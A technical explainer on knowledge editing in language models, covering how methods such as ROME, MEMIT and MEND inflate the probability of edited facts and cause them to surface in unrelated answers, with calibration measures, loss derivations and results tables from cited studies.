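# Overconfidence after model editing: why edited facts get inflated probabilities and surface in answers to unrelated questions

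## What a model edit is and what it should leave unchanged

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Most methods change a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When a user asks about the changed fact, the edited model usually gives the new answer. But it also tends to assign that answer a far higher probability than it assigns to facts from ordinary training, and it often gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

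### Facts, probabilities and the reasons for editing

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), made up of a subject s, a relation r and an object o. An edit swaps the object for a new one, o*, and the usual notation for this is (s, r, o → o*). Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, use the edit "Microsoft was founded by Bill Gates → Steve Jobs". Here s is Microsoft, r is the founder relation, o is Bill Gates, and o*, the edit target, is Steve Jobs. (The example ignores Microsoft's other founder, Paul Allen.)

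A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It contains no list of triples, so to read out a fact, a researcher turns s and r into a prompt such as "Microsoft was founded by" and looks at the probability of the continuation "Bill Gates". When a name has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. This number is the model's confidence in the answer. It applies only to that string of text after that prompt, and it can be as high for a false statement as for a true one.

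The plainest reason to edit a model is that facts go out of date. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister. Retraining would fix this, but Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, point out that it is poorly suited to correcting a handful of facts. Someone would have to find and correct every relevant passage in the training text, then pay for the whole training run. Even then, the model would recall the corrected fact only about as reliably as any other. They also consider private data that a model has memorized by accident, for which waiting until the next training run is also unattractive.

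### The editors

The simplest editor is fine-tuning (FT), which continues ordinary training on the new fact alone. Given the prompt "Microsoft was founded by", it adjusts the weights in small steps, each making "Steve Jobs" a more likely continuation. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-family models this way gave high accuracy on the changed facts but almost none on the unchanged ones.

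Their remedy was norm-limited fine-tuning (FT-L), which works like plain fine-tuning but lets no weight move further than a fixed distance from its starting value. This limit must be chosen carefully, because the model doesn't learn the new fact if it is very tight, and the method amounts to plain fine-tuning if it is loose.

Mitchell and colleagues built MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning, the direction in which the weights would have to move. Small auxiliary networks convert this gradient into a different weight change and apply it in a single step. These networks are trained beforehand on many example edits, to favor the right answer to reworded questions and avoid any shift in the model's output on unrelated inputs. In GPT-style models, MEND changes the feed-forward modules, or MLPs, in the last three transformer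 blocks.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is based on the hypothesis that MLPs in a model's middle layers store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL to these MLPs, at the last token of the subject's name. They treat each MLP as a lookup table in which the subject's name produces a key and a weight matrix turns the key into a value, a vector that carries what the model has stored about the subject. ROME searches for a value that makes the model output o*, then alters that one matrix so that the key for "Microsoft" retrieves it. The key depends only on the subject's name, not on the relation.

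*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends this to many facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLP layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J) and solves for all the new facts together. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to MEMIT. The filter removes from the weight change whatever would alter the layer's output for a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples, which stands in for everything the model should keep. The method is meant for sequential editing, where one model receives many edits one after another or in successive batches. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the original results up to 3,000 edits and found that performance fell off after about 5,000. They also found that the filter does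 not protect everything even at the smaller scale. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for neighboring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89 to 69 out of 100.

The last method leaves the weights alone and places the new fact in the prompt, ahead of the question. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines such an in-context edit as text that, when added before the query, changes the output from the old object to the new one. It may be one sentence or a longer series of demonstrations, some of which restate facts that should not change. These edits can also change answers about neighboring facts. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest earlier method of choosing demonstrations by reinforcement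 learning preserved only 41 percent of the neighboring answers tested, while the paper's own method preserved 63 percent.

All the editors except the last need access to the weights, so most experiments use open models of roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters, often GPT-2 XL or GPT-J.

### Three requirements and two data sets

An edited model should give the new answer, give it even when the question is reworded, and leave other facts unchanged. In the running example, it should answer "Steve Jobs" to both "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" and "Who established Microsoft?", and it should still name Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon. Mitchell and colleagues call these requirements reliability, generality and locality, while the ROME and MEMIT papers call them efficacy, generalization and specificity. Specificity and locality usually both mean the degree to which an edit leaves everything outside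 its scope unchanged, but Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, reserve "locality" for edits that change only a small part of the weights.

Researchers can test the first two requirements with a few questions each. The third covers every other question, so they can test only a sample, and the result depends on how they choose it.

The two standard data sets differ in which facts they check an edit leaves unchanged. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering collection that researchers have adapted for editing. In a typical record, from Zhu and colleagues, the model learns that the Della Pia Glacier is in, say, Asia instead of Antarctica, and then has to answer a reworded question about the glacier's continent. To check that unrelated facts stay the same, zsRE adds a question about a randomly chosen one. Editors pass this test easily. When Meng and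 colleagues tried seven editors on GPT-2 XL, all of them scored within about a point of the unedited model. They concluded that random questions are poor at detecting damage, which is more likely to appear in facts close to the edited one.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a dataset for testing whether an edit changes the intended fact and leaves others unchanged. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to edit in, reworded versions of it, and a set of neighborhood prompts, which cover the same relation for other subjects that share the old object. If the edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the neighborhood prompts are about the locations of other Paris landmarks, which should stay the same.

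Testing an editor with false facts has two advantages. First, a model may already rate a true answer as likely before the edit, which makes the editor look better than it is. CounterFact avoids this by using false objects that start with low probabilities. Second, a false target makes it clear where an answer came from. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) uses the Louvre example because a model that puts the museum in Rome can only have got this from the edit. Similarly, if "Steve Jobs" appears as the answer to a question about Microsoft's founding date, the error can be attributed to the edit rather than the training data. The drawback is that a false fact conflicts with much else that the model has learned, so results from such edits may not carry over exactly to genuine corrections. zsRE partly fills this gap, since *Mass-Editing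 Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT, used it to insert true facts.

### Wanted consequences and spillover

A model edit should also change facts that depend on the edited one. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model should answer that Microsoft's founder attended Reed College, not Harvard. The edit gives no reason to change the company's founding date.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) made this distinction testable in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions under six criteria. Some criteria test whether the consequences of an edit follow. Under "compositionality", the model has to combine the new fact with another one, as in the college question. Other criteria test whether unrelated facts stay the same. "Relation specificity" asks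 about the same subject under a relation that the edit should not affect, as in the question about the date. The team separated the two kinds of facts by hand, listing the relations that depend on each edited relation and treating the remaining facts about the subject as ones to keep. Another team might classify some relations slightly differently, but there is little room to dispute that an edit to the founder should leave the founding date unchanged.

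Spillover occurs when an edit raises the probability of the edit target on inputs where the target is not a correct answer. The following cases come from the running example.

| Question | Right answer before the edit | Right answer after the edit | "Steve Jobs" as the edited model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | correct |
| Who established Microsoft? | Bill Gates | Steve Jobs | correct (paraphrase generalization) |
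| Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Harvard | Reed College | spillover |
| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 1975 | spillover (subject overlap) |
| Who founded Amazon? | Jeff Bezos | Jeff Bezos | spillover (relation overlap) |

Answering the college question with "Harvard" means that the edit has not spread far enough, while answering "Steve Jobs" means that it has spread in the wrong form, since a person's name cannot answer a question about a college. For the last two questions, any change is unwanted.

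Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often failed both to preserve facts that should have stayed the same and to update answers that should have changed. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 38 percent on facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same, MEMIT 39 percent and MEND 34 percent. On compositional questions of the college type, ROME and MEMIT did about equally badly and MEND did worse, at 17 percent. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with edits about well-known subjects, a one-sentence prompt beginning "Imagine that" scored 78 percent on the facts to be kept, against 21 percent for ROME. The model could evidently use a false fact given in the prompt and still answer most other questions about the subject, so much of the damage must come from how ROME writes the fact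 into the weights.

RippleEdits does not show how much of this damage is spillover, because it sorts a sample of failures by putting all wrong objects and unrelated text into one category, "noise", without separating out the cases where the wrong object was o*.

### Two observations to explain

On CounterFact prompts, unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true object a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher, on average, than the false one. Presumably the model never learned many of these facts well. Meng and colleagues found in 2022 that the false object led by 97.9 points after a ROME edit and by 98.8 after plain fine-tuning. On GPT-J the leads were 99.4 and 99.9, respectively. A lead can't be larger than the leading object's probability, so the edited models must have given o* an average probability of about 98 percent or more. An edit can meet all three requirements without a probability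 this high, because to take hold it only has to make "Steve Jobs" more probable than the other candidates.

A single example from Benz and colleagues suggests that edited and learned facts differ in how the model processes them, as well as in their final probabilities. They tracked the top-ranked next word across the layers of GPT-2 XL after the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, "South", for South Africa, reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24.

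After an edit, o* also appears in answers to questions where it is wrong. In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct a small T5 model's answer about who was president of Mexico, and the model then named the same man as the country's vice president. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in 2024. They edited GPT-J with ROME and then asked about other facts concerning the edited subject, such as "When was Microsoft founded?" The average probability of o* rose from 0.6 to 54 percent, while that of the correct answer fell from 7 to 2 percent. On multi-step questions like the one about the founder's college, the probability of o* rose from 0.3 to 41 percent.

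Edited facts may surface in answers to unrelated questions because their inflated probabilities let them displace the correct answers. But both problems could also come from a common cause in the way editing methods write facts into the weights, and in that case limiting the model's confidence in an edited fact would not by itself keep it out of unrelated answers.

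## How confident edited models are in their new facts

An edited fact's probability is inflated if it is higher than it should be. Researchers have used four standards for what it should be. Edited models are overconfident by some of these standards, though many are underconfident by one of them.

| Standard | When "Steve Jobs" counts as too probable |
|---|---|
| Natural recall | The edited model gives it a higher probability than an unedited model gives to facts from pretraining |
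| Evidence | Its probability is higher than the support for the new fact warrants |
| Accuracy | Answers that the model gives with this much confidence are right less often than the confidence implies |
| Relevance | It gets more than a negligible probability on a question it can't answer, such as when Microsoft was founded |

### Compared with facts the model already knew

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), later retitled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization*. They asked three unedited models questions from CounterFact and averaged the probability of the correct answers. They then edited 1,000 facts, one at a time, and averaged the probability of the new answers. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, a version of ROME that can also write several facts at once.

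| Model | Facts from pretraining | New facts, EMMET | New facts, MEMIT | New facts, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

In every case, models gave edited facts a higher average probability than facts they recalled naturally, by 0.23 to 0.59. Gupta and colleagues write that the average was 98 to 99 percent for both EMMET and AlphaEdit, but in their table AlphaEdit falls in that range only on GPT-2 XL. When they stopped the optimization at about the point where the new fact ranked first, the averages fell to between 0.14 and 0.61.

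The result depends on which pretraining facts went into the baseline. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the average probability "with which the model predicts the fact correctly" and don't say whether they left out facts the model didn't know. They probably did, because unedited GPT-2 XL barely favors the true objects over improbable false ones across all of CounterFact, so the true objects' average probability must be far below the baseline of 0.39. An average that high makes sense if it covers only the questions the model got right. In that case, edited facts still exceed the average for facts the model knows comparatively well.

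The gap in probability between edited and recalled facts supports the claim of overfitting, meaning that the optimization has fitted its few training examples too closely. Gupta and colleagues also see clear overfitting in how much probability edited models put on one answer when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. That concentration isn't enough evidence by itself, because an unedited model can also give the next word a probability near 1, for instance halfway through a famous name.

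That gap may look wider than it should, because an editor raises the new fact's probability on one particular prompt. Testing with the same prompt gives the edited fact an advantage that pretraining doesn't give to any single CounterFact question. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wording in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the edit target had an average probability of 99.4 percent on the editing prompt and 80.3 percent on reworded prompts. With MEMIT, the figures were 96.8 and 62.4 percent. Before editing, the target's average probability was below 1 percent on both kinds of prompt.

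Some of the inflation therefore remains when the prompt is reworded, but much of it depends on the exact wording. The MEMIT result also differs from the 0.65 to 0.77 that Gupta and colleagues found on other models, so the choice of editor alone doesn't determine how large the inflation will be.

### Compared with the evidence for the fact

Matching natural recall may be the wrong goal. If someone had proof that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, a probability of 0.98 would be reasonable, and the 0.39 that GPT-2 XL gives to a familiar fact would look too low. But most editors receive only a prompt and a target, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation, as Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024).

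Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Their standard is a Bayesian agent, which assigns each belief a probability and weighs new evidence against what it already has. Two Bayesian agents with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so the right confidence in an edited fact depends partly on what the model had learned before.

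Nobody can work this out for ordinary language models, because nobody has a full account of what their training text implies. The team therefore built a small world in which they could. They turned 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. They deliberately made the corpus noisy. Each pairing of a subject and a relation appears in ten plain sentences, of which at least six name the true object and the others may name a different one. Some relations also depend on others. For example, where a person studied makes certain occupations more likely.

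The Bayesian agent reads the same corpus and counts. In the simplest case, its probability for an object o is

P(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n_o′)

where n_o is the number of sentences that name o for this subject and relation, and the sum runs over all the candidate objects. The 1 added to each count means that the agent starts out with no preference among them. For a relation that depends on another, such as occupation, the agent averages over the possible places of study, weighting each by its probability.

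Suppose eight sentences named Bill Gates as Microsoft's founder, two named Steve Jobs, and there were no other candidates. The agent would give Jobs a probability of 3/12, or 0.25. One more sentence naming Jobs would raise this only to 4/13, about 0.31. The new fact would have to count as 168 sentences to bring the agent to 0.95, and as 438 to bring it to 0.98. Editing a fact in at 0.98 therefore has the same effect as adding that much evidence, whether or not the evidence exists.

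Hase and colleagues gave each new fact the smallest weight that brought the agent's probability for it to at least 0.95. They then edited the language model with a form of fine-tuning that closely resembles ROME, and compared its probabilities with the agent's on 5,000 test cases. Editing reduced the average gap between the two on the editing prompt from 0.23 to 0.05. Near-certainty was almost right on this prompt only because the researchers had assumed strong evidence, and it would have been too high with weaker evidence. The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities ended up above or below the agent's, although a model that gave every new fact a probability of 1 would also miss a target of 0.95 by 0.05.

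The edited model did much worse on what followed from the new fact. In one test, the team changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended, which should have made "politician" a more likely occupation for her than "Hollywood producer", but the model still rated "Hollywood producer" as more likely. When an edit changed the agent's answer to a dependent question like this one, the model gave the agent's new answer 1 percent of the time, and the average gap between the model's probabilities and the agent's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

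The edited model's confidence also didn't carry over to a restatement of the fact. The corpus also contains sentences that label a fact as true or false, so the researchers could compare the model's probability for an object with its probability for "true" after the complete statement. The two differed by 0.40 on average before the edit and by 0.52 after it. A model this small reasons poorly even before editing, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Still, the edit evidently raised the probability of one continuation far more than it raised anything resembling belief in the fact.

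A model's uncertainty can appear in its wording as well as in its probabilities. It could give "Steve Jobs" a probability of 80 percent, or give nearly 100 percent to "Steve Jobs, I am 80% sure of it". Hase and colleagues note that an editing method may change the first kind of confidence without changing the second, and that it is unclear which kind better reflects what a given model has learned. This matters most for chat models, because training on human feedback tends to move expressions of uncertainty into the text or remove them.

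### Compared with how often the answers are right

A model is well calibrated, in the usual sense, if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, give the example of a help system that sends out the model's answer only if its probability passes a threshold, and otherwise refers the question to a person. The system would send out wrong answers if the model were overconfident, and would refer questions the model had answered correctly if it were underconfident.

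They measure calibration by sorting answers into bins according to confidence, ten bins of equal width in their case. For each bin b, they compare the average confidence, conf(b), with the share of right answers, acc(b). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, where n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N the total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The miscalibration score (MCS) keeps the sign of each gap:

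MCS = Σ (n_b / N) · (conf(b) − acc(b))

A positive MCS means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. The bins cancel out in the second formula, so MCS is average confidence minus overall accuracy. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of MCS, and the two are equal only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

Hasegawa and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned for chat or instructions. They edited them with ROME, MEND and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. One edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. They counted "United States of America" as the right answer for the unedited model and "Syria" for the edited one. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the edit, and a model that confidently answers "Syria" would be overconfident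 if judged by real-world facts.

The table gives the results for the base models after ROME applied counterfactual edits from a Wikidata collection. Average confidence is the sum of accuracy and MCS.

| Model | Accuracy, editing prompt | Confidence, editing prompt | MCS, editing prompt | Accuracy, reworded | Confidence, reworded | MCS, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
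| Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.05 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | +0.05 | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 |

On reworded prompts, nine of the ten models were underconfident after ROME and eight after IKE. For Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B with ROME, ECE equals the absolute value of MCS to three decimals, so these models were underconfident throughout the confidence range, not just on average. After MEND, eight of the ten models were overconfident, but many of the edits had failed. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave the new answer for only 8 percent of reworded prompts. The zsRE results after ROME and IKE also lean toward underconfidence, like the Wikidata ones, but two entries in the zsRE table can't be right, because one implies an average confidence above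 1 and the other has an MCS whose absolute value is larger than the ECE.

It seems well established that these edited models are underconfident on reworded prompts. The evidence is weaker for the paper's further conclusion that editing shifts models towards underconfidence, because a model that is rarely right has little room to be underconfident. Before editing, Llama 3 8B answered 25 percent of the reworded prompts correctly with an average confidence of 0.13, which gives an MCS of −0.12. After ROME it answered 69 percent correctly with an average confidence of 0.55, and its MCS was −0.14. The gap widened slightly, but confidence rose from half the accuracy to about four fifths. The unedited Qwen models had zero accuracy, which looks more like a problem with matching answers than a lack of knowledge, and with zero accuracy an MCS can only be positive.

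Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editors leave confidence low because nothing requires them to raise it further once the new answer ranks first. This is hard to reconcile with their own results on the editing prompt, where ROME raised average confidence above 0.9 in most of the base models, more than ranking first requires. More likely, ROME's effect carries over only partly to other wordings, which is often enough to rank the new answer first but not to make it nearly certain.

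Tuning with human feedback tends to have the opposite effect. After ROME, the base version of Llama 2 7B had an MCS of −0.10 on reworded prompts, while the chat version had +0.03. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore think the effects of editing and tuning can cancel out, so an edited chat model may look better calibrated than an edited base model even though neither process aimed at calibration.

Researchers have reported that models can have too little confidence in new facts supplied in the prompt, the opposite of the problem with facts written into the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bi and colleagues found in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) that stubborn knowledge in the weights can limit the influence of a new fact in the prompt. Their method, DecK, aims to strengthen the new answer by contrasting the model's output scores based on the new fact with those based on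 its stored knowledge. Consistent with this finding, IKE produced the new answer for 82 percent of reworded prompts on the base version of Mistral-7B, but with an average confidence of only 0.63.

### Compared with what the question asks

Hasegawa and colleagues used only prompts that asked for the edited fact, so they didn't test whether "Syria" would also turn up when someone asked about DiCaprio's profession. The relevance standard applies to such questions, where o* is wrong no matter how good the evidence for the edit is. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of spillover "editing overfit" and look for it on questions that contain s or r, explicitly or implicitly.

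A model can fail this test and still be underconfident about the edited fact. Suppose it answers ten reworded questions about Microsoft's founder with "Steve Jobs", each with a probability of 0.8. All ten answers count as correct, so MCS is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which means the model is underconfident on these questions. Suppose it also answers ten questions about other facts with "Steve Jobs", each with a probability of 0.5. All ten answers are wrong, so MCS is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, which means the model is overconfident on them.

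Pooling the two kinds of question would hide the fact that their errors run in opposite directions. With ten of each kind, the combined MCS is +0.15, which suggests mild overconfidence. With twenty-five questions about the edited fact and ten about other facts, it is exactly zero, although the model's confidence is wrong on every question. ECE would still be about 0.29, which indicates a problem but not the direction of the errors. A calibration score for an edited model therefore means little without a description of the questions.

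Wang and colleagues' measurements on GPT-J after ROME edits allow a check on this reading. They didn't compute MCS, but their figures give a lower bound for it if the model's answer is taken to be the most probable one. On questions about other relations of the edited subject, o* had an average probability of 48.4 percent and the correct answer 3.3 percent. The correct answer was more probable than o* in only 11.9 percent of cases, so accuracy was at most 11.9 percent. Average confidence was at least 48.4 percent, since the most probable answer is at least as probable as o*. MCS on these questions was therefore at least +0.36.

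The same reasoning gives lower limits on MCS for questions about the edited fact itself. On reworded prompts, o* was more probable than the old object in 99.6 percent of cases and had an average probability of 80.3 percent, so MCS was at least about −0.19. On the editing prompt, the figures were 99.9 and 99.4 percent, so MCS was at least about −0.005. The limit for reworded prompts is consistent with the underconfidence that Hasegawa and colleagues found in other models, but it doesn't prove that this model was underconfident, because a third answer may sometimes have been more probable than o*. On the editing prompt, any underconfidence must have been small.

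In this model, the probability of o* falls gradually as the question moves away from the editing prompt, from 99 percent to 80 and then to 48. But the right answer remains o* under any rewording and changes as soon as the question concerns another relation. An edited model can thus assign too little probability to "Steve Jobs" when asked "Who established Microsoft?" and far too much when asked for the founding date.

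This also limits what a general correction could achieve. Hasegawa and colleagues mention temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's output scores by one constant, making every answer distribution sharper or flatter without changing which answer ranks first. Sharpening would raise confidence in the new fact when it is the right answer, but it would also raise confidence in "Steve Jobs" wherever that answer already leads on an unrelated question. Flattening would lower confidence in both cases.

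## Why training on one fact pushes its probability towards certainty

Fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights in different ways, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they share the same main loss, the number that training reduces. This loss, cross-entropy, falls as the edit target becomes more probable after the editing prompt. It keeps falling until that probability reaches 1, so training keeps raising the model's confidence long after the new answer ranks first.

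### The loss and its gradient

A model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all tokens j. Take "Steve", the first token of the edit target, and write p for its probability and z for its logit. The loss is

L = −log p = −z + log Σ exp(z_j)

and its derivatives are

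∂L/∂z = p − 1, and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for every other token i.

Gradient descent raises the logit of "Steve" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives "Steve", and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push weakens as p grows but reaches zero only at p = 1, which no finite logits can produce.

| Probability of the target | Loss | Upward push on its logit | Log-odds |
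|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

Once p exceeds 0.5, "Steve" must be the model's top answer. It often becomes the top answer earlier, because tens of thousands of other tokens split the remaining probability. Yet raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 still removes 85 percent of the loss that remained at 0.5.

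Pretraining uses the same loss without making every fact certain, because its text is varied. If a share q of the passages containing a prompt continue with a given token, and the model gives that token probability p, the average derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit is p − q, which is zero when p = q. Suppose "Microsoft was founded by" continued with "Bill" in 40 percent of passages and with "Paul", "two" or something else in the others. The loss would then be lowest with "Bill" at 0.4. An edit supplies only one continuation, so q is 1 and the same loss can drive the edited fact's probability close to 1.

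### Raising one logit or lowering the others

The log-odds in the table are log(p / (1 − p)). Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, write them as

log(p / (1 − p)) = z − log Σ exp(z_i)

where the sum now leaves out the target. The loss depends only on this difference, so it falls by the same amount whether the target's logit rises or the others sink.

Training pushes the other logits down unequally. The push is strongest on "Bill", weaker on other plausible names and almost zero on nonsense. Lowering them all equally would give the same distribution as raising the target's logit by that amount. The loss depends only on the target's probability, so at p = 0.9 it is 0.105 whether the remaining tenth goes to "Bill" or to "banana". But suppressing "Bill" can affect the rest of the model's knowledge, because the weights that suppress it after this prompt also help to produce answers to other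 prompts, and "Bill" may be the right answer to some of them.

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured how far the probabilities of tokens other than the target had drifted from those of the unedited model. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. On the editing prompts, the divergence was 8.97 for LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, 5.60 for AlphaEdit, and 0.15 for KLOD, their own objective. KLOD penalizes this drift and stops raising the target's probability once it reaches a set level. Predictions on unrelated prompts also moved, by 10.1 for LocFT-BF and 1.1 for KLOD. These figures were measured after thousands of edits, so they don't show how much drift a single edit causes.

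### ROME's search for a value

ROME first applies this loss to a single vector inside the model, and only then changes the weights. In the running example, the first stage works as follows.

1. Choose the place. Meng and colleagues used layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and, within the prompt, the last token of the subject's name, here "Microsoft".
2. Compute the key. The model reads "Microsoft" after 20 short random texts, ten of five tokens and ten of ten. ROME averages the activations that enter the matrix it will edit, which makes the key less dependent on any one context.
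3. Search for the value. All weights stay fixed. ROME replaces the MLP's output at "Microsoft" with an adjustable vector v, then runs "Microsoft was founded by" after each random text. Gradient descent adjusts v to make "Steve Jobs" more probable in all of these contexts.
4. Restrain the search. The model also reads "Microsoft is a", and a penalty grows as its predictions there move away from those of the unedited model. The purpose is to keep Microsoft a company while its founder changes.

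The quantity that ROME minimizes is

L(v) = (1/N) Σ −log P_v(o* | x_n + prompt) + β · D(v)

where x_n is one of the N random texts, P_v is the model's probability with v in place, D(v) is the KL divergence on "Microsoft is a", and β is its weight. The vector at the end of the search is v*.

According to the paper, the search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the total loss falls to 0.05. *compute v*, a published implementation of this stage, has the same threshold and adds a penalty on the size of the change. No part of the total can be negative, so the search can stop early only if the target's own loss is 0.05 or less, which means a probability of at least e^−0.05, or about 0.95. The code averages the loss over the target's tokens, so the search could stop when a two-token name has a probability of about 0.90. If the total never gets that low, the search runs for all its steps.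 It never checks whether the new answer already ranks first.

Some of the near-certainty in edited models therefore comes from where researchers chose to stop training. In the same paper, plain fine-tuning stopped at a loss of 0.03, equivalent to a probability of 0.97, and in the MEMIT paper Meng and colleagues stopped their fine-tuning baseline at 0.01, equivalent to 0.99. These probabilities are close to the confidence of edited GPT-2 XL, which is about 98 percent or more after either ROME or fine-tuning. ROME probably ends above its stopping probability of 0.95 because its steps are large and because its loss limit of 0.05 also includes the penalties.

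The strength of the restraint in step 4 is less clear, because the ROME paper gives β as 100, while the MEMIT paper lists 0.0625 as the default in ROME's code for GPT-J. With the smaller value, a divergence of 0.16 on "Microsoft is a" adds only 0.01 to the loss.

### Writing the value into the weights

The second stage changes one weight matrix, W, into Ŵ, which produces v* when it receives the key k*. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT both try to produce the new values for the new keys while preserving the matrix's outputs for a large sample of other keys, K₀.

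ROME makes the second aim an exact requirement, Ŵk* = v*, and disturbs the other outputs as little as it can while meeting it. MEMIT instead minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors:

λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of all the new facts, and λ sets the weight on preservation. Neither version contains a probability. The first stage sets how strongly v* favors "Steve Jobs", and the second only determines how closely the matrix reproduces v*.

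With exact equality, the matrix reproduces v* in full. For a single edit, the least-squares solution moves the output only part of the way from its old value to v*. The fraction is

s / (1 + s), with s = k*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k* / λ

so a larger λ leaves the output further from v*. This agrees with an experiment in the MEMIT paper, in which raising λ on GPT-J preserved more of the model's behavior but made edits less successful.

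MEMIT may have left new facts less probable than EMMET did in the previous section's comparison because it wrote them incompletely, whereas EMMET uses an equality constraint. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, which introduced EMMET, reports results that test this. The team used ROME and MEMIT to make single edits from a sample of 1,000 CounterFact facts, first changing only one layer and then spreading the change over several. The table gives the average probability of the new object minus that of the old one on the editing prompt, in percentage points.

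| Model | ROME, one layer | MEMIT, one layer | ROME, several layers | MEMIT, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.9 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 91.3 |

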